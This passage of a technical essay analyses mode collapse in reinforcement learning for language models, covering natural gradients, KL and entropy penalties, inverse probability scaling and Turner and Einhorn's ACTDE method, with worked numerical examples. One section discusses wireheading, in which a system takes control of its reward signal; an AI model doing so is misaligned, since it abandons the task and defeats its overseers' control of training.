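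The exact natural gradient instead changes the log-odds between two actions by α times the difference in their rewards, which is zero for a tie. The ratio therefore stays at 1.5, and the policy ends at 60% "wedding" and 40% "party". *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies this update with the classical multiplicative weights algorithm, which multiplies each probability by a factor exponential in the action's advantage. For tasks with many states, *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the continuous-time natural gradient ends at the optimal policy closest to the initial one, in a suitable measure of distance. These results hold only for exact gradients, since sampled updates with b = 0 can lock a run onto one good word.

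Ties between optimal actions have also complicated convergence proofs. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) assumes a unique optimal policy to prove a convergence rate, and notes that problems arise when the learner commits to one optimal action at the expense of another.

### The claim of inevitable, exponential collapse

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same dynamics. They argue that maximising expected reward drives the probability ratios between outcomes apart exponentially, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or optimisation algorithm. Their theorem concerns a softmax policy under the exact gradient and gives the growth rate of the log-ratio between outcomes i and j as

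π(i) × A(i) − π(j) × A(j)

where A is the advantage and the step size is left out. The theorem is correct. For the two words it gives 2Δ × p(1 − p), the rate derived above.

A positive growth rate in the log-ratio does not imply that the ratio grows exponentially. Sinha and colleagues reason that once this rate is positive for the leading outcome, the log-ratio grows linearly and the ratio exponentially. That would require the rate to stay above some fixed positive number, but the leading outcome's advantage shrinks towards zero as its probability approaches 1. At the initial rate of 0.025 per step, the odds of "wedding" would reach about 10^110 to 1 after 10,128 steps. They actually reach 999 to 1, because they grow in proportion to the number of steps, t. For two equally good words, the ratio grows more slowly still, roughly like √t.

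An early lead can also be reversed, contrary to the paper's claim. In the earlier example, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, the 0.9 action has by far the largest product of probability and advantage, so by the paper's argument the policy should converge on it. But once V rises above 0.9, that action's advantage turns negative and its logit starts to fall, and under the exact gradient the policy converges on the best action.

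If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy does not change, however uneven its probabilities are. The likelier of two equally good outcomes gains on the other only while there is a worse outcome to eliminate. The algorithm also matters, since the exact natural gradient separates outcomes with unequal rewards exponentially but leaves tied ones at their initial ratio. The narrower conclusion is that, with plain softmax gradients and no penalty, unequal rewards eventually lead to a deterministic policy, and so do unequal starting probabilities among tied best actions.

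### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

To prevent the collapse, Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome before the REINFORCE update. The average change in the logit of outcome i is then proportional to

r(i) − π(i) × (sum of all rewards)

This is zero when every outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The exact dynamics provably converge to that distribution when the rewards are non-negative and not all zero. For example, "wedding" and "party", with rewards of 1 and 0.5, would end at probabilities of 67% and 33%. Two words with a reward of 1 and a third with a reward of 0 would end at 50%, 50% and 0%.

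The natural gradient and inverse probability scaling both divide by the sampled action's probability, but the natural gradient changes only that action's logit. Inverse probability scaling keeps the whole REINFORCE gradient, which raises the sampled logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. Lowering the other logits balances the updates, because a likely action's logit falls more whenever the learner samples something else. The average update is the gradient of the sum of r(i) × ln π(i), so the method fits a distribution to the rewards instead of maximising their average.

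As a result, the final probabilities depend on where the reward scale has its zero. Rewards of 11 and 10 lead to a split of 52% and 48%, while rewards of 1 and 0, with the same gap, lead to 100% and 0%. If the method is combined with a baseline, the baseline must therefore be subtracted after scaling. Subtracting it from the scaled reward leaves the average update unchanged, as usual, but subtracting it from the raw reward changes the endpoint. With b = 0.4, for example, the two words' rewards would become 0.6 and 0.1, and their probabilities would end at 86% and 14%.

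Sinha and colleagues built the correction into GRPO and called the result IPS-GRPO. It estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the sampled group, with a minimum value to prevent very large weights. They first tested it on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one region, despite an entropy bonus, while IPS-GRPO covered all four. The distance to the reward-proportional distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003.

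A second grid had two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO reached both early in training but later ended almost always at the one with 35 paths, again despite an entropy bonus. IPS-GRPO kept reaching both at similar rates, although it still settled on a few of the paths to each.

The language-model experiments used HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that a fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B model recovered when sampled repeatedly, averaged over five seeds. FlowRL, the third method, is designed to match a reward distribution.

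| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

In a molecule-design task, the correction produced 7,371 distinct molecules scoring above 0.8, compared with 5,695 for the established method REINVENT. With a stricter requirement on how the molecules could be synthesised, it produced 1,478, compared with 1 for REINVENT. These are averages over three seeds.

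The gains are large but depend on the settings. On causal graphs, recovery ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across fifteen combinations of group size and minimum probability, with no steady trend. The headline figure is the highest of the fifteen, though even the lowest was slightly above GRPO. The experiments support the correction better than they support the exponential theory, because none of them measured how fast the ratios grew.

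The method also needs outcomes that recur within a group. If a model writes sixteen essays and no two are the same, each has an estimated frequency of one in sixteen. The correction then multiplies every reward by the same number, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that factor. Before the method could help with free text, someone would have to decide which answers count as the same outcome.

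### Penalties that leave a mixture

A more common way to get a final policy that still mixes actions is to add a penalty to the objective. A KL penalty subtracts β times the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over actions drawn from the policy π. Here π_ref is a fixed reference policy and β sets the penalty's strength. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into an entropy bonus and a reward for actions that are likely under the reference policy. If the reference policy is uniform, this reward is constant, so an entropy bonus is a special case of a KL penalty.

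*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. Maximise the sum of π(a) × r(a) − β × π(a) × ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over all actions, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) equal to a common constant gives

r(a) − β × (ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + 1) = constant

and solving for π(a) gives

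π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula through control theory in the 2000s to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, and says that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose two actions earn 10 and 11 and the reference policy is an even split. The odds of the better action are exp(1/β). At β = 1 they are 2.7 to 1, so the policy ends at 73% and 27%. At β = 0.1 they are about 22,000 to 1, and the worse action has a probability of 0.0045%. Only the difference between the rewards, Δ, matters, so rewards of 0 and 1 would give the same results. To end at 90/10 from an even reference, β must be Δ / ln 9, which is 0.46 for these rewards and 0.23 for "wedding" and "party".

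A strong penalty can still leave the policy nearly deterministic. If the reference policy gives the better action a probability of only 1%, the final policy puts 97% on the worse action at β = 1 and more than 99% on the better one at β = 0.1.

The penalty differs from a baseline in what it does near certainty. With an even reference, the average change in L under REINFORCE becomes

2α × p(1 − p) × (Δ − βL)

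With any unbiased baseline, the factor p(1 − p) slows learning but never reverses it. The term −βL makes the average update push the policy back towards the mixture once L exceeds Δ/β. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that with exact gradients and an entropy bonus, no action's probability tends to zero and the policy approaches the regularised optimum exponentially fast.

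How well a KL penalty prevents the policy from becoming nearly deterministic depends on its coefficient, β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that KL and entropy penalties prevent mode collapse, because every action that the reference policy allows keeps a nonzero probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula, because a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, give an example with β = 0.001 and rewards of 1 and 0, where the optimum multiplies the reference odds by about 10^434, leaving the lower-reward option a nonzero probability too small to matter in practice.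 Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove more generally that for any fixed β, a large enough reward gap between the best and second-best strategies puts nearly all the probability on the best. If there are two strategies and the reference policy gives them equal probability, a gap of 4.6 × β puts 99% on the better one.

With such a small β, the length of training usually sets the limit. For "wedding" and "party" at β = 0.001, the penalty would stop L from growing only at 500, but 10,128 steps of REINFORCE raise it to only about 6.9. At that point, the penalty offsets only 1.4% of the reward's effect. A rough estimate of L for a run is therefore the smaller of Δ/β and the value from the training formula.

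This may explain the results of an experiment by Jia and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with ratios of reward gap to β of 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Accuracy levelled off earlier at higher ratios, and the lowest ratio gave the lowest final accuracy. Differences between the optimal policies probably did not cause this, since even a ratio of 200 makes the optimal policy practically deterministic. But the settings with higher ratios also had larger reward gaps, which speed up learning.

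Among equally good actions, the penalty preserves the reference policy's proportions at any strength. If the 30/20/50 starting policy is the reference, the optimum keeps "wedding" and "party" at 1.5 to 1 whether β is 1 or 0.001. This is much better than the 38 to 1 that the unpenalised gradient produces, but a good answer that is rare under the reference policy stays rare relative to the other good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore add a bonus to good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Two answers end up equally likely if the rarer one's reward is higher by β × ln(ratio of their reference probabilities). At β = 0.1, that is a bonus of 0.04 for "party".

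An entropy bonus, whose reference is uniform, evens out the probabilities of the good actions but also keeps some probability on the bad ones. Lochab and colleagues state that a small enough bonus makes it exactly optimal to spread all the probability evenly over the correct outputs. But for a bonus of size τ, the formula still gives each incorrect output exp(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one. At τ = 0.05 that is about two in a billion, which is negligible for three words. But a language model can write far more than a billion wrong answers to a prompt, and together they would outweigh the correct ones.

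The penalty also has to stay in place. In another experiment with Qwen3-8B, Jia and colleagues trained for 500 steps with an entropy bonus, added to the loss in one run and to the reward in another, then for 500 more without it. Both bonuses raised entropy while they were in place. After they were removed, the runs returned towards the baseline run and finished no more accurate than it. This fits the formula, because removing the bonus also removes the mixed optimum.

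### When determinism is the right result

If one action is the best, choosing any other loses reward. At β = 1, the policy that chooses between rewards of 10 and 11 gets an average of 0.27 less per choice than it would by always choosing 11. That loss is hard to justify for a model that must give the single correct answer to a sum. Low entropy in such a case may only mean that the policy is confident and correct. Jia and colleagues improved several training methods by dividing a fixed total reward among each prompt's correct answers, and entropy often fell while accuracy rose.

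Spreading probability among equally good actions doesn't lower expected reward, so there is no reason to prefer a deterministic policy among them. Variety is also safer if some correct outputs might stop working after training. Lochab and colleagues prove that when the number that might fail is limited, an even spread over all correct outputs keeps the most probability on working ones in the worst case. If "wedding" became unacceptable, the 97% policy in the table above would have 2.5% left on a good word, while an even split would have 50%.

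Barzdukas and colleagues produced an extreme version of this failure. They fine-tuned a small language model to answer as one of two characters with equal probability. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions alone made the model almost always answer as Alice. This near-deterministic policy was optimal in training because Alice was the better action there. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A but fell from 40% to zero on B, although the underlying questions were the same.

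When it is unclear how much variety a policy will need, a mixed policy is safer to keep, because making a policy more deterministic later is easier than making it less so. Choosing the most probable action at each decision makes any policy deterministic without further training. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 makes a policy less deterministic, but it also makes bad actions more probable. At a temperature of 2, the policy in the last row of the table would give "party" a probability of 14% instead of 2.5%, but the worthless third word would also rise from 0.01% to 0.9%.

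## Using the taken action's value as the baseline without a correction

A KL penalty keeps a policy mixed by adding a term to the objective. Turner and Einhorn proposed changing the baseline instead in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a June 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They objected that the usual advantage lets one kind of event, such as writing "wedding", reinforce a policy without limit. They wanted each kind of event to supply only a fixed total amount of reinforcement.

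In a task with several steps, the usual signal after taking action a in state s is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. Turner and Einhorn's action-conditioned TD error, ACTDE, changes the last term:

r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)

In a bandit, no further state follows the action, so the two signals are r − V and r − Q(a). Subtracting Q(a) was meant to imitate a reward prediction error. The learner predicts the reward after it has picked an action, so when that action is unusual, the prediction should take it into account.

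The worked example uses a simpler update than REINFORCE. It adds the whole signal to the taken action's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged. Unlike the natural gradient, it doesn't divide the signal by the action's probability. With an exact V as the baseline, each logit changes on average by the step size times π(a) × (Q(a) − V), just as under REINFORCE. With other baselines, the average changes under the two updates can differ.

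### A state-value critic that jumps

In the example, the policy chooses between "wedding" (reward 1) and "party" (reward 0.5), starting with equal probabilities. The critic's estimate of V starts at 0, and both step sizes are 1, so each update sets the estimate to the latest reward.

| Sample | Signal, r − V | Change in logit | Probability of "wedding" | New estimate of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. wedding | 1 − 0 = 1 | wedding +1 | 73% | 1 |
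| 2. party | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | party −0.5 | 82% | 0.5 |
| 3. party | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | none | 82% | 0.5 |
| 4. wedding | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | wedding +0.5 | 88% | 1 |

From the second sample on, the baseline is always the previous reward. Repeating a word therefore changes nothing, while every switch widens the gap between the logits by 0.5. A switch to "party" lowers the "party" logit because the reward is below the baseline, and a switch back to "wedding" raises the "wedding" logit. Since a softmax policy never stops switching, the gap has no upper limit.

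The gap grows more and more slowly because switches become rare. If the first sample is "wedding", the policy needs about 650 samples on average to reach a gap of 7, where "wedding" has a probability of 99.9%, and about 12,800 to reach a gap of 10.

### The same samples with a critic for each action

ACTDE keeps a separate estimate for each word. Both estimates start at 0, and everything else stays the same.

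| Sample | Signal, r − Q(a) | Change in logit | Probability of "wedding" | New estimates, wedding and party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. wedding | 1 − 0 = 1 | wedding +1 | 73% | 1 and 0 |
| 2. party | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | party +0.5 | 62% | 1 and 0.5 |
| 3. party | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | none | 62% | 1 and 0.5 |
| 4. wedding | 1 − 1 = 0 | none | 62% | 1 and 0.5 |

Each word's logit rises by the amount of that word's reward, then stops changing. The policy stays at 62% "wedding" and 38% "party", however long training continues. This policy is the softmax of the rewards and does not maximize expected reward.

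### Why the policy stops there

Let η be the policy's step size and α, from here on, the critic's. After the policy samples action a, the two updates are

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η × (r − Q(a))

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (r − Q(a))

where θ(a) is the logit. The same error drives both lines, so the logit always changes by η/α times the change in the critic's estimate. It follows that

θ(a) − (η/α) × Q(a)

never changes, whatever order the samples come in and however noisy the rewards are. If the policy started at π₀ and the critic at Q₀, then at every moment

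π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp((η/α) × (Q(a) − Q₀(a)))

With fixed rewards, Q(a) approaches r(a) as long as the policy keeps sampling a. If the critic also started at the same value for every action, Q₀ cancels out and the policy ends at π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β), rescaled to sum to 1, with β = α/η. This is exactly the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β relative to the starting policy. When the two step sizes, α and η, are equal, a policy that starts at 90% "wedding" ends at 94%.

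ACTDE stops at this policy because the critic's errors reach zero, but it does not hold the policy there as a KL penalty does. If something else later pushes the policy towards "wedding", such as an update in another state that shares parameters, the penalty pushes it back. ACTDE does not, because the critic's predictions are still correct and the signal is still zero.

A reader of Turner and Einhorn's post asked whether ACTDE amounts to training a network to predict rewards and then sampling from a transformation of the predictions. The formula shows that it does for a table of logits, because the policy is always a function of the starting policy and the critic's current estimates. The reply in the discussion agreed for a uniform starting policy, but pointed out that with language models one usually wants to start from a pretrained policy.

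With fixed rewards and a critic starting at 0, ACTDE is equivalent to an environment that gives a smaller reward for each repeated "wedding". The nth sample of a word adds η × r × (1 − α)^(n−1) to its logit, which is what a learner with no baseline would add if the reward were multiplied by 1 − α after each sample. The two differ once the true reward changes, because a schedule based only on counting would not respond to the change as ACTDE does.

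Turner and Einhorn had not analysed multi-step tasks and thought that logits might still grow without limit in them. In the tabular case, the logits stay bounded if the critic learns from the same signal as the policy. The logits and the critic's estimates then still change in proportion, and the estimates stay bounded when rewards are bounded, γ is below 1 and V(s′) is the policy's average of the estimates for s′. If learning converges, the final policy is mixed and is a softmax over its own action values. This is generally not the KL-regularised optimum, which also accounts for penalties in later states.

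### The critic's starting point decides what the policy learns

Under ACTDE, the policy learns from the critic's errors, so it learns nothing if the critic is accurate from the start. Training the critic before the policy is a sensible precaution when V is the baseline, but under ACTDE it removes those errors before the policy can learn from them.

A partly trained critic can even shift the policy toward the worse action. Suppose the critic starts at 0.9 for "wedding" and 0.3 for "party", like the faulty critic in the discussion of bias. These estimates are too low by 0.1 and 0.2, so with equal step sizes "party" gains 0.1 more than "wedding". A policy that started at 90% "wedding" ends at 89%.

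The scale of the rewards sets how mixed the final policy is. Multiplying both rewards by ten widens the final gap from 0.5 to 5 and raises the final probability of "wedding" to 99.3%. Raising η relative to α has the same effect. With a KL penalty, β is an explicit setting, but under ACTDE the ratio of two step sizes determines it implicitly, and people usually tune step sizes for speed and stability.

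Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the final policy, but it can greatly change how long learning takes to reach it. In Turner and Einhorn's other example, the rewards are 10 for pizza and 11 for cookies, and they correctly calculate a final policy of 27% pizza and 73% cookies. With both step sizes at 1 and the critic at 0, sampling pizza first adds 10 to its logit. This leaves cookies with a probability of 0.0045%, so it takes about 22,000 more samples on average to get cookies. If cookies are sampled first, it takes about 60,000 to get pizza.

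The post's appendix raises the question of whether higher rewards everywhere encourage temporary mode collapse. The calculation shows that they do if the critic starts far below the rewards. Starting the critic at 10.5 for both actions avoids the problem. The logit for pizza then falls by 0.5, the logit for cookies rises by 0.5, and the policy reaches 27% and 73% after sampling each action once.

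### Noisy rewards leave noisy logits

If the rewards are noisy, the critic's errors never die out. With a constant step size, the estimate for an action keeps scattering around its true value with variance

s² × α / (2 − α)

where s² is the variance of the reward. The logit scatters in proportion. Suppose s is 0.5 and both step sizes are 0.1. After many samples of each word, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.16 around its average of 0.5, so the probability of "wedding" usually lies between 58% and 66%. With both step sizes at 1, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the usual range is 45% to 77%. Bad luck also lasts longer than good luck, because a word whose logit has dropped comes up less often and so takes longer to recover.

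At least the noise does not build up in tabular ACTDE, because each logit remains tied to an estimate that stays near the true value. By contrast, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) describes training in which accumulated variance gradually degrades the distribution that a language model is learning to match.

The logit is no longer tied to the critic's estimate if only the critic's step size shrinks. If the critic averages all past rewards for an action, its step size is 1/n at the nth sample, while η stays constant. The critic's estimate then converges to the action's true mean reward, but each new reward still differs from the average because of noise. These differences are uncorrelated, so the logit follows a random walk whose variance grows in proportion to n. Both step sizes must shrink together for the policy to settle.

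### Bounded logits can still be deterministic

Turner and Einhorn also applied ACTDE to wireheading, in which a system takes control of its reward signal instead of doing the task. In their example, eating pizza gives a reward of 10, wireheading gives 100, and the policy already picks wireheading 99% of the time. They conceded that a policy trained with ACTDE would still mostly choose wireheading, but wrote that the probability would stop rising at about 99.98%.

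The 99.98% figure is wrong under the paper's own rule. The logit gap between wireheading and pizza starts at ln 99, or about 4.6, and the rewards add 90. The resulting gap of 94.6 gives pizza a probability of about 8 × 10^−42. The policy would not reach that endpoint, because sampling wireheading once adds 100 to its logit, after which pizza would practically never be sampled. Ending at 99.98% would require a policy step size about 0.044 times the critic's.

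ACTDE's logits stay finite, as Turner and Einhorn said, but at this reward scale that does not keep the policy from becoming nearly deterministic. REINFORCE would leave pizza with more probability. By the formula for exact REINFORCE with two actions, a million steps at a step size of 0.001 leave the worse action with a probability of about 1/(2 × 0.001 × 90 × 1,000,000), or 0.0006%. REINFORCE's logits have no upper limit, but they grow too slowly to approach ACTDE's fixed gap in any practical run.

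### The rule is not exact for REINFORCE

The quantity stays constant only because each update changes one logit, by an amount that does not depend on the policy. REINFORCE multiplies the signal by the one-hot vector for the sampled action minus the policy's probabilities, so the effect of an error depends on how likely the action was when it was sampled. Two runs that correct the same errors in a different order then end with different logits.

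As before, both step sizes are 1, the critic starts at 0 and the policy starts at an even split. The table gives the final probability of "wedding".

| Update with Q(a) as the baseline | First sample is "wedding" | First sample is "party" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole signal added to one logit | 62% | 62% |
| REINFORCE | 57% | 68% |
| Natural gradient | 10% | 94% |

In each case the policy stops changing once it has sampled both words. Under REINFORCE, sampling "wedding" early makes "party" less likely, and less likely actions get larger updates, so "party" gains more when it is sampled. The natural gradient amplifies this effect by dividing by the probability. With very small, equal step sizes, the order of the samples no longer matters under REINFORCE, but the policy ends at about 58% rather than 62%.

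Anyone who uses Q(s,a) as the baseline in ordinary policy gradient code should therefore expect the policy to stop changing early, but not to match the softmax of the rewards. A neural network complicates this further, because an update for one action also changes the logits of other actions and the critic's other predictions.

### The prisoner's dilemma experiment

Einhorn tested ACTDE on a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models. It had three layers, an embedding dimension of 12 and a vocabulary of two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect". The model took the history of moves as input and produced the next move, which was played against its own previous move. The reward was 0.5 for cooperating after cooperating, 2 for defecting after cooperating, −0.74 for defecting after defecting and −1.76 for cooperating after defecting.

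With later rewards discounted by half at each step, the best strategy from either start is to alternate. It is worth 1.49 after a cooperative move and −1.02 after a defection, compared with 1.00 and −1.26 for always cooperating.

Turner and Einhorn reasoned that if ACTDE collapsed onto one strategy here, their theoretical predictions would be wrong for neural networks. PPO almost immediately learned to alternate and put nearly all its probability on that strategy. The results hardly varied between runs, and rescaling the advantages to a standard mean and spread made little difference.

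The ACTDE policies stayed mixed but were inconsistent. The average probability of alternating across ten trials rose above 90%, then declined to about 70% after 10,000 epochs. In one trial it fluctuated between about 40% and 90%. Turner and Einhorn thought the policies might be converging to either a softmax over the strategies' returns or a uniform policy, and leaned towards the uniform policy after a trial with different payoffs. They said it would be disappointing if ACTDE generally converged to a uniform policy.

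The tabular formula suggests that this experiment could hardly distinguish convergence to the predicted policy from the network losing what it had learned about the rewards. For a table with equal step sizes, an even starting policy and a critic at 0, the endpoint is to switch moves 56% of the time after either move. This differs from a softmax over the strategies' average returns, which would give alternating about 42%, and always cooperating and always defecting about 29% each, because ACTDE chooses one move at a time rather than a whole strategy. With these payoffs, both processes would therefore produce roughly the same result, a slow return towards an almost even policy.

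The early rise above 90% does not fit the equal-step table well, because the action values behind that endpoint differ by only about 0.25. Turner and Einhorn also reported that the results depended on implementation choices, including the critic's loss function, whether the two value estimates shared gradients with the rest of the network, and whether the code rescaled the signals. Rescaling is a danger for ACTDE because the method stops only because its errors shrink towards zero. Dividing a batch of errors by their standard deviation makes small errors large again.

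So the experiment supports the claim that ACTDE can avoid PPO's rapid collapse in a network, but not the claim that it leads to a predictable mixture. The task also had one best strategy, so mixing lowers reward, and the experiment didn't test whether ACTDE preserves several equally good answers.

### Whether the jumping critic causes the collapse

A commenter objected to the wedding example, arguing that the advantage is correct as defined and that the value estimate jumps only because the critic's step size is constant, here 1. On this view, unstable value estimates do not cause mode collapse. The reply was that ACTDE settles even with a constant step size, so the jumping estimate was the cause in this example.

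The commenter is right about the cause. Let b be any estimate that stays between the two rewards. Each sample of "wedding" raises its logit by 1 − b, and each sample of "party" lowers its logit by b − 0.5, so the gap never shrinks. If the gap stayed below some limit, both words would keep at least some probability c, and the gap would widen on average by at least

c × (1 − b) + c × (b − 0.5) = 0.5 × c

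at every step, which would eventually take it past any limit. The argument applies to an estimate that jumps, one that averages all past rewards, one that freezes and an exact V. It also rules out a suggestion in one of the post's footnotes that a shrinking critic step size would probably stop the growth.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* also uses an exact V, which does not jump, to prove that the natural gradient reaches the best action. Turner and Einhorn's remedy still works in the tabular example, but because ACTDE no longer compares one action with another, not because it steadies the critic.

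### Whether exploration is the real issue

Another objection was that policies collapse because they learn only from what they have already tried. The classic requirement for avoiding this is that a learner try every action infinitely often while becoming greedy in the limit. Methods designed to meet this requirement usually need to estimate uncertainty as well as an average. For instance, an upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus to actions the learner has seldom tried.

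In Turner and Einhorn's example of why exploration matters, "We had a party at Chuck E. Cheese" (an American restaurant chain) earns a reward of 2. With V as the baseline, a plain "party" earns less than the average and becomes less likely, so the policy may never sample the better continuation. After the four samples in the tables, "party" has a probability of 12% with V and 38% with ACTDE. If the policy continues "party" with the restaurant's name 1% of the time, it will sample the better sentence about three times as often with ACTDE.

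ACTDE does not solve exploration, though. When rewards are high and the critic starts at 0, ACTDE can stay on the first action for tens of thousands of samples, as in the pizza example, and it has no measure of uncertainty to correct this. Better exploration would not prevent the loss of variety, because a learner that tries every action and then becomes greedy ends with a deterministic policy whenever there is a single best action.

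Later work on language models connects the two problems. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of final answers even on questions the model had not solved, where it had no correct answer to concentrate on. The paper proposes that a model first concentrates its answers on the questions it can solve, and that this concentration spreads to the others. This spread requires shared parameters, so a guarantee for a table of logits, like ACTDE's, does not rule it out. The paper also tests several UCB bonuses as remedies, comparing them with GRPO.

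The discussion also raised the opposite danger, that trying every action is harmful when a mistake is irreversible. A learner that breaks its leg while exploring may be unable to try anything else. ACTDE does not protect against this, because it learns that an action is bad only by sampling it.

### Whether regularisation already does the job

One commenter pointed out that KL and entropy penalties already prevent collapse and have a well-understood optimum. Turner and Einhorn had hoped that ACTDE might reduce the need for a KL penalty. In the simplest case, ACTDE and the KL penalty have the same endpoint, so the choice between them depends on how reliably each reaches it. The penalty works with an ordinary unbiased baseline, does not depend on the critic's initial errors, and can use any reference policy. ACTDE does not require keeping a reference model and evaluating it during training,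 but it reaches the endpoint exactly only under an update that hardly anyone uses.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that lost diversity is often the correct solution to the objective, not a failure to optimise it. ACTDE shares the endpoint of KL-regularized RL when its critic starts with the same value for every action, so it can lose diversity for the same reason, and it also keeps rare good answers rare.

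Regularisation does not always help language models, however. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that the usual entropy bonus helps them little, because a model has a huge number of possible responses and very few are optimal. The paper proposes AEnt, which measures entropy only over a reduced set of tokens and limits the bonus. ACTDE does not reward uniform randomness if it starts from a pretrained policy, but neither does a KL penalty towards that policy.

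### Whether some choices should be deterministic

A commenter argued that a learner choosing between ice cream and a slap in the face should almost always choose the ice cream once it knows the difference. A learner that settles on a fixed mixture keeps choosing the worse option some of the time. At 62% and 38%, the two-word policy earns 0.19 less reward per choice than always writing "wedding", or about 1,900 less over 10,000 choices.

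The reply rejected the idea that a system learns from reward what is best. On this view, reward shapes how the system makes decisions, and a line of reasoning can be sound without unlimited reinforcement. That is a reason to limit how much training strengthens a habit, but such a limit does not by itself make a harmful action rare enough.

Another commenter gave two examples with specific rewards. In the first, saving a life earns 10 and murder earns −10. With equal step sizes and equal initial probabilities, ACTDE ends with a murder probability of about two in a billion. In the second, a robot earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for potentially injuring a coworker. ACTDE then ends at about one potential injury for every 24,000 boxes, which is too high for any warehouse to accept. A larger penalty or a higher η/α would lower the rate, but someone would have to work out the required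 value in advance, so a deterministic rule is clearly better for a choice like this.

A mixed policy loses less reward when there are many good actions. Overman and Bayati, in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, analyse a learner that picks actions by a softmax over their average observed rewards and lowers the temperature over time. With rewards of 1 or 0 and enough actions close to the best, its average regret over T steps grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of actions is also of order √T. When the learner picks something other than its current favourite, it usually picks another good action. With a small, fixed number of actions, the same kind of rule can fail. The result applies only loosely to tabular ACTDE, which also keeps a softmax over estimated values but never lowers the temperature. Still, it suggests that a writing assistant with many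 acceptable sentences would lose less reward from a mixed policy than a warehouse robot would.

### No published test on a language model

Turner and Einhorn planned to compare ACTDE with PPO on pretrained language models playing text adventures, but the models failed to learn the games, so there was nothing to compare. The code did run on a model with 20 billion parameters. Turner and Einhorn invited others to try ACTDE in RLHF and warned that it might not work well at that scale. No one appears to have published such a test or a direct successor to the method since.

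The most similar later method is Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling, which changes the objective rather than the baseline. Changing the rewards has opposite effects on the two methods. The table gives the final probability of "wedding", with equal step sizes and equal initial probabilities for ACTDE.

| Rewards for "wedding" and "party" | ACTDE | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
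| 1 and 0.5 | 62% | 67% |
| 10 and 5 | 99.3% | 67% |
| 101 and 100.5 | 62% | 50.1% |

Adding a constant to every reward changes the result of inverse probability scaling, but multiplying every reward by a positive constant does not. The opposite is true of ACTDE's endpoint. A learned reward model usually has an arbitrary zero, which favours ACTDE, but its units are often just as arbitrary. Sinha and colleagues have tested inverse probability scaling on language models, whereas ACTDE's only reported neural network results come from models with a two-token vocabulary.

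## Choosing a baseline when training language models

When a language model trains on mathematics or programming, a checker typically gives each finished answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. If we treat the whole answer as one action, the state value of a prompt is the policy's solve rate, p, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. The exact value of p is unknown and changes during training, so most baselines estimate it, either with a trained critic or from other answers to the same prompt. A few newer baselines are deliberately set above or below p.

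### Formulas, costs and signs of failure

PPO's critic is a second neural network that predicts the reward. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), it is typically as large as the language model and notoriously unstable to train. Choi and colleagues estimate that it roughly doubles memory use and the computation needed for optimization. The critic can make a new prediction at every token, based on the text so far. *Le Critique* (2026) explains that this adds no bias because a token's baseline may use any information that is independent of that token given the text before it.

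The main alternative is to sample a group of G answers to each prompt. The leave-one-out method (RLOO) compares each answer with the mean reward of the others, while GRPO uses the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

leave-one-out: A_i = r_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

GRPO: A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

A_i is the advantage of answer i and applies to every token of that answer. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) describes leave-one-out code in which the loss is −A_i times the answer's log-probability, with A_i held constant.

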